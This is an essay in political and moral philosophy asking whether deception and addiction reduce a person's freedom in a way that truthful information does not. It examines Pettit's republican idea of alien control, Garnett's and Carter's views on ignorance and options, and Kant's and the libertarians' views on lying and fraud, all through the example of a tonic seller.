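# Do deception and addiction reduce freedom in a way that telling the truth does not?

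## The question, and the kinds of freedom and influence it concerns

Philosophers have long asked which influences on a person's choices make her less free. Physical force and threats are the standard examples. Deception and addiction are harder to classify. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing her to believe something one thinks is false. She still makes up her own mind, but on bad information. An addiction is a strong and lasting motive to use a drug or repeat an activity, which persists despite serious harm to the person. Someone who acts on it may get exactly what she craves without anyone interfering. People commonly think that deception and addiction both reduce freedom, and that informing someone, which means giving her true and relevant information so that she can judge for herself, does not. But information also changes what people do, and the person who provides it often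 intends that.

Suppose that Ben sells a tonic and wants Mara, who suffers from migraines, to buy a bottle every week. He could bring this about in several ways:

- He tells her that the tonic cures migraines. It does nothing for them, and he knows it.
- He secretly laces the tonic with an addictive drug. After a few free samples she craves it.
- The tonic works, and he shows her, truthfully, that it does.
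- Researchers ran ten trials of the tonic and one came out in its favour. He describes that trial accurately and leaves out the other nine.
- She already wants the tonic but cannot afford it. He lowers the price.

In every version, Ben intends and causes the weekly purchase, Mara does what she wants at the time, and he never threatens her. The laced tonic combines addiction with deception, because Ben hides the drug he supplies. If Mara had known about the craving from the start, there would be no deception.

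The lie and the truthful demonstration together produce a puzzle. Each of these claims is plausible:

1. Ben's lie makes Mara less free.
2. Ben's telling her the truth does not.
3. Both work only by changing what she believes and, through that, what she wants.
4. A person's freedom depends only on whether she can do what she wants.

The claims cannot all be true. If the third claim is right, Mara ends up wanting the tonic in both versions, and she can buy it in both. The fourth claim then implies that she is exactly as free after the lie as after the truth, so either the first claim or the second is false.

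Rejecting the first claim is more defensible than it looks. The libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that a person is unfree to do something only if it is physically impossible for her to do it. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), even a robber's threat of "Your money or your life!" takes away no freedom until the robber carries it out. A lie that leaves every action physically possible would take away none either. Someone who finds that hard to accept might dispute the third claim instead. Mara wants relief from migraines, and a useless tonic will not give her that, so perhaps the lie affects her options as well as her mind.

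The fourth claim has the longest history. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the counterexample of a person with a psychosis who acts on hallucinations. Nothing impedes her and she does what she wants, but she hardly acts of her own free will. There is also an old worry that if freedom were the satisfaction of one's desires, a slave could become free by learning to want less. Defenders of Hobbes's general approach therefore tend to say that a free person can do whatever she *might* want to do. This answers the worry about the slave, but it doesn't distinguish the lie from the truth, because in both versions Mara could leave the bottle on the shelf if she wanted to.

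It also has trouble with cravings. The same encyclopedia's discussion of compatibilism includes the case of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father, unaware of this, lets her choose between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not want to, so it seems that she could not have picked it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), critics of Hobbes's tradition such as Immanuel Kant and Thomas Reid had already required that a free agent could have willed differently, and not merely that she could have acted differently if she had willed differently. John Locke thought this demand incoherent, since it seems to amount to asking whether a man can will what he wills. But the demand is easy enough to understand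 if Ben's drug has determined what Mara wants.

### Four kinds of freedom

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "free" in different ways. The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967 that every claim about freedom has the same form: an agent is free from some constraint to do or become something. People who fill in this form differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces liberty with the example of a driver who is desperate for cigarettes and detours to a tobacco shop before it closes, though she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about. The road is clear and no one stops her from going anywhere, but she is failing to control a desire she would rather not have. Isaiah Berlin called the freedom she has negative and the freedom she lacks positive, but Mara's case requires finer distinctions.

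*Freedom of options* means having courses of action that one would succeed in taking if one tried. Berlin compared it to the number of doors open to a person. Political philosophers disagree about whether it matters who closed a door. If someone locks Mara in her house, she is unfree to leave. If a snowdrift blocks the door, many would say that she is unable to leave but not unfree, while others equate freedom with ability and see no important difference between the two cases. Prices also affect freedom of options. If a shopper cannot pay for a jacket and tries to take it anyway, the shopkeeper or the police will intervene, which is why G. A. Cohen and others have treated lack of money as a lack of freedom and not just of means. Ben's price cut therefore gives Mara a new option. His lie does not, at first sight, take any away, since she can still buy the tonic, refuse it or see a doctor.

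*Freedom from control* is not having one's choices directed by another person's will. The snowdrift takes away options without subjecting Mara to anybody, but a person may also keep most of her options and still be under someone's direction. Garnett (2018) argues in *Coercion* that being coerced means being subject to a foreign will, not being prevented from acting. Republican political philosophers, foremost among them Philip Pettit, go further. They regard a slave as unfree even under a master who never interferes, because the master has the power to interfere. Ben is after the same purchase whether he lies to Mara or gives her an honest demonstration, so it is less obvious than it may seem that only the lie directs her choice.

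*Autonomy* is governing oneself, so that one's choices express one's own values and judgement. It does not guarantee a wider range of options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). The same encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* briefly defines an autonomous person as one who acts on considerations and desires that are "not simply imposed" from outside. The word "simply" matters because Ben's truthful evidence also reaches Mara from outside. In John Christman's more detailed theory of positive liberty, freedom depends on how a person's desires came about, not on what they are for. A woman who follows her family's strict religious doctrines is free if she weighed them rationally, aware of other reasonable options that were genuinely available to her. She is unfree if indoctrination, manipulation or deceit oppressively imposed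 her wish to conform. A lie can therefore make someone less free even if it removes none of her options.

*Free will* is the control a person needs over her choices to be morally responsible for them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in philosophical debates this usually means the control she needs to deserve praise or blame, whether or not praising or blaming her would do any good. A prisoner has few options but may still deserve blame for spitting at a guard. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* also distinguishes social freedom from free will, and from an "ethical" freedom of the kind that weakness of will reduces.

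Because these freedoms are distinct, one influence can affect some and spare others, as the laced tonic shows. The craving is an obstacle inside Mara, but Ben caused it. If she had acquired the same craving through an unlucky prescription, it would be just as strong an obstacle and would conflict just as much with her own judgement, but no other person would be using it to steer her. In either case, if she can still resist the craving with effort, she has the option of not buying.

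Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Some argue that a free agent must be able to do otherwise, and determinism leaves only one possible future. Others argue that she must be the ultimate source of her action, which she cannot be if conditions sufficient for it were in place before her birth. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. They say that irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing are constraints, but mere causation is not. So for a compatibilist, the mere fact that Ben caused Mara's purchase does not count against her freedom, whether he caused it with evidence or with a lie. Someone who thinks the lie reduces her freedom must still explain which causes do so and why. An incompatibilist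 who believes in determinism will deny that Mara has free will in any of the five versions, but can still think the lie worse for her freedom than the truth, provided that the difference concerns her options, her subjection to Ben or her autonomy.

### Kinds of influence

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power, roughly, as the ability to get someone to do what she would not otherwise do. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, observes that this definition covers physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion. So Ben has power over Mara in all five versions, but it does not follow that she is less free in all five.

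Force and threats are the easiest kinds of influence to describe. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which arranges her situation, usually through threats, so that she must act to avoid some harm. A threat is a proposal to make her worse off if she does not comply, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. On the usual view, threats restrict her freedom and offers extend it. But it is hard to say what baseline "worse off" should be measured against. In Robert Nozick's example, an owner who beats a slave every morning proposes not to beat him tomorrow if he does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Ben's price cut is an offer on either baseline, unless Mara already had a right to the tonic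 at the lower price.

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering what one takes to be good reasons. Manipulation works by leading a person's judgement, feeling or will astray, without force, threats or rational persuasion. Philosophers disagree over whether it is essentially trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason. Joseph Raz writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Joel Feinberg instead put most of these influences on one scale of force, from outright compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation towards the milder end. The scale suits nagging and emotional blackmail, but it suits Ben's lie rather badly, because the lie puts no pressure on Mara and she may buy the tonic with enthusiasm.

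Influences also differ in whether they change a person's situation, view of the facts or cravings. In a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, which Noggle retells, Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower. The police talk him down, take him for a suicide risk and bring him to the clinic, where the officer now has to admit him despite knowing that he isn't suicidal. Smith influenced the police by changing what they believed, but he influenced the officer only by changing the officer's situation. Ben's price cut likewise changes Mara's situation, while the lie, the truth and the selective report change her view of the facts. Lacing the tonic is a form of affective control because it changes what she does by acting on her cravings rather than her view of the facts.

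Whether an influence reduces freedom doesn't depend simply on whether it changes a person's mind or their situation. A threat and a price cut both change the situation, but they have opposite effects on what a person can do. A lie and a truthful demonstration both change the mind, and the question is whether the lie reduces freedom in a way that the demonstration does not.

The literature on free will offers limited help here because philosophers usually use "manipulation" to mean something far more drastic than what Ben does, such as reprogramming most of a person's mental states through neurological engineering or brainwashing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, few philosophers have explored whether everyday tactics do something similar on a smaller scale.

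### Being less free and being wronged

Ben's lie is an ordinary case of treating someone badly, but it doesn't follow that it makes her less free. Two people can be equally constrained when only one of them has been wronged. Garnett describes two pharmacists. One, in private business, charges a patient a reasonable $50 for a medicine he urgently needs. The other, who holds a public post and is required to dispense the medicine at no charge, demands a $50 kickback. Both patients face the same choice, to pay or go without, but only the second pharmacist does wrong.

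A person can also lose freedom without being wronged. Garnett gives the example of a man who often drinks and drives, and who stops only because the government threatens a fair penalty, which doesn't violate his rights. Garnett thinks the common description of this man as coerced can still be correct, because it may identify something bad in his life without implying that anyone wronged him. Garnett also borrows Stephen Darwall's example of a child who will not eat her broccoli. Self-determination is a good for her, and making her eat the broccoli takes some of it away. Doing so may still be justified, whereas making a competent adult eat it would violate a right.

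Someone can also be wronged without any obvious loss of freedom. If Mara sees through Ben's lie, she loses no freedom, but he has still tried to cheat her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case. Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to return, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems to be supporting her autonomous decision, yet it would have been better to find another way. Sarah Buss holds more generally that the duty not to deceive people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy, partly because a deceived person still makes her own choice.

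Some philosophers make wrongdoing part of the definition of a loss of freedom. For libertarians such as Nozick, an interference reduces liberty only if it violates someone's rights. Accounts of coercion divide in a similar way. On some, as Kiener reports, only illegitimate proposals coerce, while on others a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" is as coercive as a robber's threat. If wrongdoing is part of the definition, we must show that Ben's lie wronged Mara before we can call her less free, and her loss of freedom then cannot explain why the lie was wrong.

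## Whether a false belief closes off an option

One way to judge whether Ben's lie makes Mara less free is to compare what she can do before and after it. Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. In his example, the water in a river is free to run down the channel but not across it, because the banks are in the way. He thought that limits within the agent affect her power and not her liberty, so Mara's false belief could not make her less free. According to Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, Steiner holds that someone is unfree to do something only if other people make it physically impossible, so a riverbank would not count. Mara can still walk past Ben's shop with her money in her pocket, so on both views she is as free as she was before the lie.

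Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, endorses Steiner's argument for being this strict. A threat makes one course of action less attractive, and an offer makes the alternative more attractive. An offer of $10,000 not to park in a certain space will normally influence a driver more than the threat of a $10 fine. If the threat made her unfree to park there by changing her preference, the offer would too, and few people believe that the offer makes her unfree. Likewise, Ben's lie and his honest demonstration both make Mara prefer buying the tonic. If that change of preference were itself a loss of freedom, the truth would reduce her freedom as much as the lie.

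Carter does think a credible threat reduces freedom in another way, by removing a combination of actions. The robber's victim can keep her money or walk away unharmed, but she can't do both. Ben's lie doesn't seem to remove even a combination, because Mara could refuse the tonic and still do everything else she could have done before.

### Four doors

Locke, in *Of Power*, describes a man who is carried in his sleep into a room with someone he has longed to see, and locked in. When he wakes, he is glad of the company and stays willingly. Locke concludes that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom*, the man doesn't know or believe that he is unable to leave. Neither his ignorance nor his contentment changes Locke's conclusion. Flew (1989), in *The Philosophy of Freedom*, similarly says that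 a prisoner doesn't become free to leave jail by losing the wish to go.

In the reverse case, the door is unlocked but the person inside believes it is locked. In *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, Garnett (2022) discusses an example from Matthew Kramer, another philosopher who equates freedom with the absence of prevention. Bob abducts Kathy and puts her in a shed but forgets to lock it. She could escape by turning the knob, but she never tries because she is sure the door is locked. Kramer concludes that she is free to leave and merely fails to use that freedom.

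The other two combinations are easy, since someone who knows that a door is locked is unfree to leave, and someone who knows that it is open is free to. In all four cases, whether the person is free to leave depends on the lock and not on the belief, even if the belief came from a lie. If Bob had told Kathy that he had locked the shed, she could still get out by turning the knob. If Locke's man had been told by his host that he could go whenever he liked, the lock would still keep him in.

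In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man who is about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill says the onlooker may seize him "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. This definition is close to the fourth claim in the puzzle about Mara, and Flew's contented prisoner is a counterexample to it. If we count options instead, the bridge resembles Locke's room, since the man believes in a way across that isn't there. But he could have stepped onto the bridge, and the onlooker takes that option away. Doing so may still be justified, because the option was terrible. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks the onlooker should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect.

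### Knowing how

A person's beliefs may affect their freedom of options, even though the example of the doors suggests they don't. Suppose Mara's medicine is in a safe and she doesn't know the combination. Nobody stops her from turning the dial to any numbers, including the right ones, but it would be strange to say that she is free to open the safe.

Garnett's 2007 paper describes a prisoner in a cell with a combination lock, which opens if he enters 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. He doesn't know the combination, but nothing stops him from pressing those keys, and pressing them would be opening the door. If the freedom to press the keys is the same as the freedom to open the door, then either the prisoner is free to leave and his captors have failed to imprison him, or he is unfree to press keys that are within easy reach. Garnett finds both conclusions unacceptable, so he argues that these are two different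 freedoms and that the prisoner has only the freedom to press the keys.

This result follows from a simple formula: a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it were she to try. If Mara tried to open the safe, she would almost certainly fail, so she isn't at liberty to open it. Locke's man would also fail if he tried to leave, but Kathy would succeed. On this formula, ignorance reduces freedom only when it would make an attempt fail. Carter draws the same line between "knowing how" and "knowing that". Mara doesn't know how to open the safe, whereas Kathy knows how to open a door but doesn't know that this one will open.

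We can fairly ask what would happen if Kathy tried to leave, because she could at least rattle the knob to see, even though it is hard to try to do what one believes impossible. Garnett (2022) replies on more principled grounds that her belief keeps her in the shed only by removing her motive to leave, and a missing motive is not an obstacle. Similarly, a supremely virtuous person may be certain never to act badly, but she is free to do so if nothing prevents her.

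Kramer holds that not knowing how to do something reduces freedom in proportion to the difficulty of finding out. If the code to a cell is hidden inside it, the prisoner's freedom to leave depends partly on how likely he would be to find the code if he searched. By the same standard, a false instruction that Mara could check with one telephone call would reduce her freedom much less than one she could not check.

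### Measuring freedom

Garnett's main argument for counting ignorance as a constraint on freedom begins with the need to measure freedom. A group that may assemble for five minutes a year on top of a mountain is free to assemble, but it doesn't have freedom of assembly, which requires a reasonable number and variety of opportunities. Anyone who wants a society to protect freedom of assembly, speech or movement therefore needs some idea of how much of it people have. Measuring it means counting options, which many philosophers think is impossible.

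One difficulty is that someone who can raise her arm can raise it by twenty centimetres, or ten, or five, and so on indefinitely. If each of these is a separate option, everyone may have infinitely many. Garnett replies that any human being who tried to perform a completely specific movement, with the path of every particle laid down in advance, would fail. So we should count only the most specific actions that a person could carry out, and their number is finite.

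The many ways of describing a single act create a similar problem. With one kick, a footballer may score a goal, score a penalty and win the match. These are separate freedoms, because a player whose team is losing 4–0 in the final minute may be free to score but not to win. But the list of true descriptions is endless. The kick might also be the only thing she did at the exact moment an asteroid hit Alpha Centauri. Garnett says she was never free to do that, because she did not know how and would have failed if she had tried.

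The effects of an action can also go on indefinitely. Pulling a trigger, for example, can kill an archduke and so start a world war. Carter proposes to count only foreseeable effects. Garnett agrees, but thinks the restriction is arbitrary unless ignorance reduces freedom in general. Garnett concludes that anyone who measures amounts of freedom must count ignorance and physical incompetence as constraints, whatever their source.

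The argument won't persuade someone who doesn't think that freedom comes in amounts. Carter has another answer to the first difficulty, which is to treat space and time as if they came in small, equal units. Garnett objects that this approximates a quantity without explaining what the quantity is. That seems right, but the argument still concerns ignorance of how to do something, and gives no reason to call Kathy unfree.

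### An honest mistake and a lie

Garnett's formula doesn't distinguish between a person who is ignorant because someone deceived her and one who never learned the truth, but most defenders of negative liberty do. Carter and Kristján Kristjánsson both allow that ignorance can make a person unfree, but only if it is attributable to other people. For Carter, it is enough that she would fail as a result of what others have done, intentionally or not. Kristjánsson requires that someone else be morally responsible for the obstacle, and J. P. Day requires that someone else intend it. On accounts like Nozick's, which Bader calls moralised in *Liberty and justice*, a constraint makes her unfree only if it violates her rights. Otherwise she is merely unable to act.

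Suppose Mara buys the safe from Ben, locks her medicine in it and ends up with the wrong combination. She could have the same wrong number because Ben told her the right one and she wrote it down wrong, because he misread the label and passed on the wrong number in good faith, or because he lied.

| When ignorance makes a person unfree | Mara's own slip | Ben's honest mistake | Ben's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
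| Always, if she would fail (Garnett) | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| If another person's actions caused it (Carter) | Not unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| If another person is morally responsible (Kristjánsson) | Not unfree | Unfree only if Ben is responsible, for instance through carelessness | Unfree |
| If another person intended it (Day) | Not unfree | Not unfree | Unfree |
| If it violates her rights (moralised accounts) | Unable, not unfree | Unable, not unfree, unless the mistake violates a right | Unfree, if the lie violates a right |

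The rules in the lower rows can separate the lie from the mistake by Ben's intention, his fault, or Mara's rights. They don't separate them by an option that only the lie removes, because the safe stays shut in every column. This makes it doubtful that the special badness of lying has much to do with freedom of options.

There is still a case for such rules. S. I. Benn argued that we use the concept of freedom to express grievances and demand justifications, and that demanding a justification is pointless unless someone could have made things otherwise. Garnett accepts that the concept has this use but denies that it is the only one. On a purely negative view, a man born without legs is at liberty to get up and dance the bolero, which is not how most people talk. People who use a broad definition can still treat human obstacles separately, just as people who use the word "car" can still talk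 about sports cars.

### Lies about what is available and about what is good

Ben could also keep Mara from a remedy by misleading her about whether she can get it, or about how good it is. Suppose the pharmacy across the road sells a medicine that relieves migraines. If Ben falsely says the pharmacy no longer stocks it, Mara, like Kathy, still has the option, because she would get the medicine if she went in and asked. If he falsely says the pharmacy has moved across town, she may set out to buy the medicine and fail, because she no longer knows where the pharmacy is. Carter makes the same point about trains. To catch the right train to a town along the line, a traveller may need to know the train's final destination, so a lie about that destination can stop her from making the journey.

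Ben's original lie, that his tonic cures migraines, is about the tonic's quality, and it doesn't prevent his customer from going to the pharmacy. Carter says that advertising and emotive propaganda affect people's inclinations, and that being disinclined to do something is different from being unfree to do it. The customer's weekly spending on the tonic leaves her with less money for other things, but it would do so equally if the tonic worked.

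Yet Mara may also be free or unfree to relieve her migraines. If Ben's lie has convinced her, she will try to relieve them by drinking the tonic, and she will fail. Had he said nothing, she might have gone to the pharmacy and succeeded. Garnett's formula then implies that the lie has taken away her freedom to relieve her migraines, though not her freedom to buy the medicine that would do it. But if no available remedy worked, Mara was never free to relieve her migraines, and the same lie takes no such freedom from her. A lie about availability can therefore reduce her freedom of options if it misdirects her attempt, and a lie about quality can do so if it makes her fail at something she would otherwise have managed. Anyone who thinks the lie makes Mara less free whether or not an effective remedy is available must have another kind of freedom in mind.

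Informing people can add options in the same way that lying to them can remove options. If Ben tells Mara the right combination, she becomes free to open the safe. In Carter's political example, a government bars some people from studying medicine. A twenty-year-old barred for ten years is already unfree to perform a certain operation at thirty, because she won't know how. Telling Kathy that the shed is unlocked adds no option on this account, although it may be the most useful thing anyone could say to her. Ben's honest demonstration adds an option if Mara knew of no way to relieve her migraines. If she already had a remedy that worked as well, he has mainly affected which one she prefers. Carter thinks that no supporter of negative freedom would say that rational persuasion makes a person unfree.

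False beliefs about threats are harder for this approach. In an example from Garnett's 2022 paper, a master implants a chip in a victim's heart and can kill the victim at any moment by pressing a button. The victim obeys every order. After five years the chip breaks, but neither of them knows, and they carry on as before for another five. The victim can disobey and survive only in the second five years, and knows how to then, since refusing an order takes no special knowledge. If freedom depended only on options, the broken chip would have restored all the freedom that the master took away. Garnett thinks that the victim remains unfree for all ten years, because the master's will still governs what the victim does.

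## Whether a liar controls a person in a way that an adviser does not

If the victim with the broken chip is still unfree, freedom from control may also explain better than freedom of options what Ben's lie does to Mara. But Ben also tries to influence her when he tells the truth, so we need an account of control on which he controls her by lying but not by giving the honest demonstration.

### Control and alien control

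Philip Pettit offered such an account in *Republican Freedom: Three Axioms, Four Theorems* (2008). He begins by defining control in general. A controls B's choice, to some extent, if A wants B to choose in a certain way and acts so as to make that choice more likely. Ben does this in all five versions of the story. An honest demonstration that raises the chance of a purchase from one in ten to nine in ten gives him as much control in this sense as a lie that raises it by the same amount.

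Someone choosing between several options can normally think of each one, "I can do that." Pettit calls A's control over B *alien*, and so a threat to B's freedom, if it makes this thought false of some option or leads B to think it false. Locking a door makes the thought false, and bluffing that the door is locked leads B to think it false. Sincere advice that B may ignore does neither. It is still control, because it makes the choice A wants more likely, but B can do everything she could do before and she knows it.

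On this account, interference takes four forms. A can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, mislead B about it, or impair her ability to choose. Pettit counts overloading someone with information as interference, so even true statements can be a means of alien control. If Mara asks Ben about side effects and he hands her nine hundred pages of accurate laboratory records an hour before she has to decide, she is no better able to judge than if he had refused to answer.

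A penalty belongs on the list because, as Pettit explains, it replaces an option with a different one. A robber's threat turns keeping your money into keeping it and being shot. A reward usually adds an option instead, as Ben's price cut does if Mara can decline it and pay the full price. A reward she couldn't refuse would replace one of her options, as a penalty does, even if she welcomed it.

### A lie about the tonic's merits

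This account handles Kathy's shed better than counting options does. If Bob tells her he has locked the door, she wrongly thinks she can't leave, and his control is alien even though the door is open. The same is true of Ben's lie that the pharmacy no longer stocks a migraine medicine.

Ben's original lie is harder to classify. When he tells Mara that the tonic cures migraines, she can buy it, refuse it or go to the pharmacy instead, and she knows that she can do any of these. He hasn't made any statement of the form "I can do that" false for her, or led her to think that one is false. Taken literally, the 2008 definition puts this lie in the same class as sincere advice.

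We might try to fix this by describing her options more fully. Ben has led Mara to believe falsely that she can relieve her migraines by drinking the tonic. But the definition covers only cases in which someone thinks she can't do something. It would cover a lie that disparaged the pharmacy's medicine but not one that praised the tonic, although either might lead her to buy the tonic. With these fuller descriptions, the definition would also cover a doctor who correctly tells Mara that the tonic is useless, since the doctor leads her to think that she can't relieve her migraines with it. So the definition should cover both the false belief that one can do something and the false belief that one can't, but it should exclude true beliefs.

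Pettit's more recent account does roughly this. It says that someone misrepresents an option by misleading a person about its "availability or character", and whether a tonic works is surely part of its character. But any option has countless characteristics, and most lies about them wouldn't matter. If Ben says the bottle was made in Portugal when it was made in Spain, Mara is hardly less free. Pettit holds that a penalty creates a new option only if the person isn't indifferent to it, which suggests a test for which lies matter. By that test, a tonic that works and a tonic that doesn't are different options for Mara, and she is wrong about which she has. If she bought the bottles only for their blue glass, the lie about migraines would leave her choice as it was.

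Steiner, Carter and Kramer would say that this changes the subject from freedom to knowledge. Pettit replies that inducing someone to misunderstand her options "surely reduces" her freedom, so a theory that counts only prevention as a loss of freedom conflicts with a natural intuition. He adds that such a theory makes freedom a less demanding and less important ideal. Neither point should move an opponent much. The first relies on the intuition in dispute. As for the second, an ideal can be demanding simply because it combines several different goods.

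There is a better argument for treating the lie as a form of control. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, quotes the philosopher Lars Svendsen, who writes that a successful lie directs the hearer's thoughts "according to my will rather than an independent reality". When Ben is honest, what Mara believes depends on whether the tonic works, because he wouldn't tell her that it worked if it didn't. When he lies, she believes whatever suits him. This also explains why Ben wouldn't control her in the same way if he sincerely but wrongly thought that his tonic worked. She would be just as mistaken, but control in Pettit's sense requires the power to hinder someone's choice at will, and Ben wouldn't have chosen his mistake.

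However, the same reasoning makes some honest advisers look like controllers. Pettit compares a person whose options are all open, but at someone else's discretion, to a visitor facing a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. He thinks the doorkeeper controls the visitor's choice even if every door stays open. Suppose the tonic works and Ben truthfully demonstrates it, but he would have faked the demonstration if necessary, and Mara would never have found out. She has no false beliefs about what she is buying, but it was up to Ben whether she would, so he resembles the doorkeeper. A scrupulous doctor whose patients cannot check what they are told would resemble the doorkeeper too.

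A republican already holds that a slave is unfree under a kind master, and so can accept that a person is less free when an adviser could lie to them with impunity, even if the adviser never does. On this view, published trials, second opinions and penalties for fraud protect freedom even when nobody is lying, because they remove that power. But most people would draw the line elsewhere, since this view implies that a patient whose honest doctor could lie undetected may be less free than a customer whose lying salesman would soon be found out.

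### Good faith

In *Freedom and Persuasion* (1967), Stanley Benn counted persuasion as rational to the extent that the substance of an argument persuades the listener, rather than the speaker's manner, authority or personal hold over them. Such an argument would be just as good coming from someone else, so it gives the speaker no special power. This test excludes hypnotic sales patter from rational persuasion, but not a well-constructed lie. If Ben forges a trial report, the figures in it may be all that persuades Mara.

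Benn also used the idea of good faith to separate persuasion from manipulation, as Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, report. They adopt the same condition and test it on a smoker who gives up after talking to a friend. They consider four versions:

- The friend accurately reports a surgeon's lecture on the dangers of smoking.
- The friend misremembers the surgeon's figures and exaggerates them.
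- The friend exaggerates them deliberately, out of concern for the smoker.
- The friend reports them accurately and the smoker mishears.

Burnell and Reeve think that only the deliberate exaggeration is manipulation. They argue against the political scientist Alan Ware, who held that someone is manipulated only if he doesn't know or doesn't understand how the other person is affecting his choices. But the smoker understands this no better when the friend misremembers, or when the smoker mishears, than when the friend lies. If the three cases differ, the difference must lie in the friend. Burnell and Reeve suggest considering how the smoker would react if he found out what had happened, since people respond differently to a lie and to a bad memory.

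According to Burnell and Reeve, a persuader acting in good faith may want a particular result and arrange his case to achieve it. He must offer what he thinks are good reasons for someone in the listener's position, though he needn't act on them himself. One smoker can in good faith persuade another to quit, and a Labour voter can persuade a neighbour that her interests lie with the Conservatives. The persuader must also be willing, in principle, to answer questions and admit his own doubts. So Ben can act in good faith while hoping to make money, as long as he believes in the tonic and would tell Mara about any reservations.

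Burnell and Reeve also separate persuasion from bargaining. A friend who warns the smoker about disease is reporting a consequence of smoking. If he instead threatens to end the friendship, he is adding a consequence of his own and is no longer persuading. By the same standard, Ben's price cut is bargaining, not persuasion.

They conclude that manipulation violates a person's autonomy, while persuasion leaves the decision her own and her capacity for choice intact. The smoker's case supports only part of this. Whether his friend lied or misremembered, he relies on exaggerated figures and has the same capacity to choose. If the lie does more harm to his autonomy, then autonomy must depend partly on why other people told us what they did. Freedom from control plainly does depend on this, because only the friend who lies has decided what the smoker will believe.

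### Whether it matters that the hearer can refuse to believe

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), his work on law and the legitimate use of force, Immanuel Kant held that everyone has an innate right to outer freedom, which means independence from constraint by another person's choice. In his view, merely telling people things doesn't infringe this right, even if what one says is untrue and insincere, because it is up to them whether to believe it.

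Kant was much stricter in ethics. He treated lying as always wrong, and in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the companion volume, he described it as a violation of the liar's duty to himself. In an essay from the same year he condemned even a lie told to a would-be murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Mahon reads Kant as arguing there that such a lie should be a crime, which is hard to square with the permission in the *Doctrine of Right*. But Kant objects in the essay that lies undermine the trust on which contracts and all legal rights depend. He says that they wrong humanity in general, and doesn't claim that the murderer has lost any freedom.

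Pettit tolerates advice because the hearer can ignore it, and Kant tolerates untruths for a similar reason. If that reason shows that an adviser leaves Mara free, it seems to show that a liar does too.

One reply is that Mara can protect herself from Ben's lies only by ignoring his honest information too, because he has made the two look alike. She also can't simply decide what to believe, since she has to go by the evidence, and a liar tampers with it. Her ability to refuse belief therefore protects her only if she has some way to tell when to use it. She is likely to have one when a stranger on a train claims to be a duke, but unlikely to when a chemist lies about what is in his own bottles.

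Kant did make an exception for lies that directly deprive someone of what is hers, such as a false claim that she has signed a contract. It isn't obvious whether Ben's lie is of this kind, since Mara hands over her money willingly. Modern libertarians have a similar difficulty. They believe the state may use force only to protect people's rights over their bodies and property, and they usually hold that it may forbid fraud as well as violence and theft. James Child argued in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* (1994) that their principles don't justify forbidding fraud, because a defrauded buyer agrees to the exchange and nobody forces her. If her false belief is enough to invalidate her agreement, then valid consent requires more than the absence of force, and libertarians who treat the absence of force as sufficient elsewhere have to explain why it isn't sufficient here.

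The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard had treated fraud as a form of theft. On his view, Mara parted with her money on the condition that she would get a cure. She didn't get one, so the money is still hers and Ben is keeping it without her consent. This argument works when the lie is about the terms of the exchange, but it works less well if Ben describes the tonic accurately and falsely says he needs the sale to pay for his daughter's operation, because Mara then receives exactly the bottle she paid for. Benjamin Ferguson, in *Can Libertarians Get Away With Fraud?* (2018), agrees with Child that libertarianism by itself neither prohibits exchanges based on deceit nor makes them invalid. But he thinks libertarians can still call them invalid if they add a separate theory of what is morally permissible.

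Rothbard's argument would entitle Mara to a refund, but it doesn't show that the lie made her less free. Suppose Ben tells her the same lie but gives her the tonic for free, because a sponsor pays him for every regular user. Mara loses no property, but Ben steers her as he did before. If the lie made her less free when she paid for the tonic, it presumably still does when she gets it for free.

### Force and lies

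Other parts of Kant's ethics connect lying more closely with the freedom of the person deceived. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender can't possibly agree to this plan, because it works only if he doesn't know about it. The borrower therefore uses the lender merely as a means.

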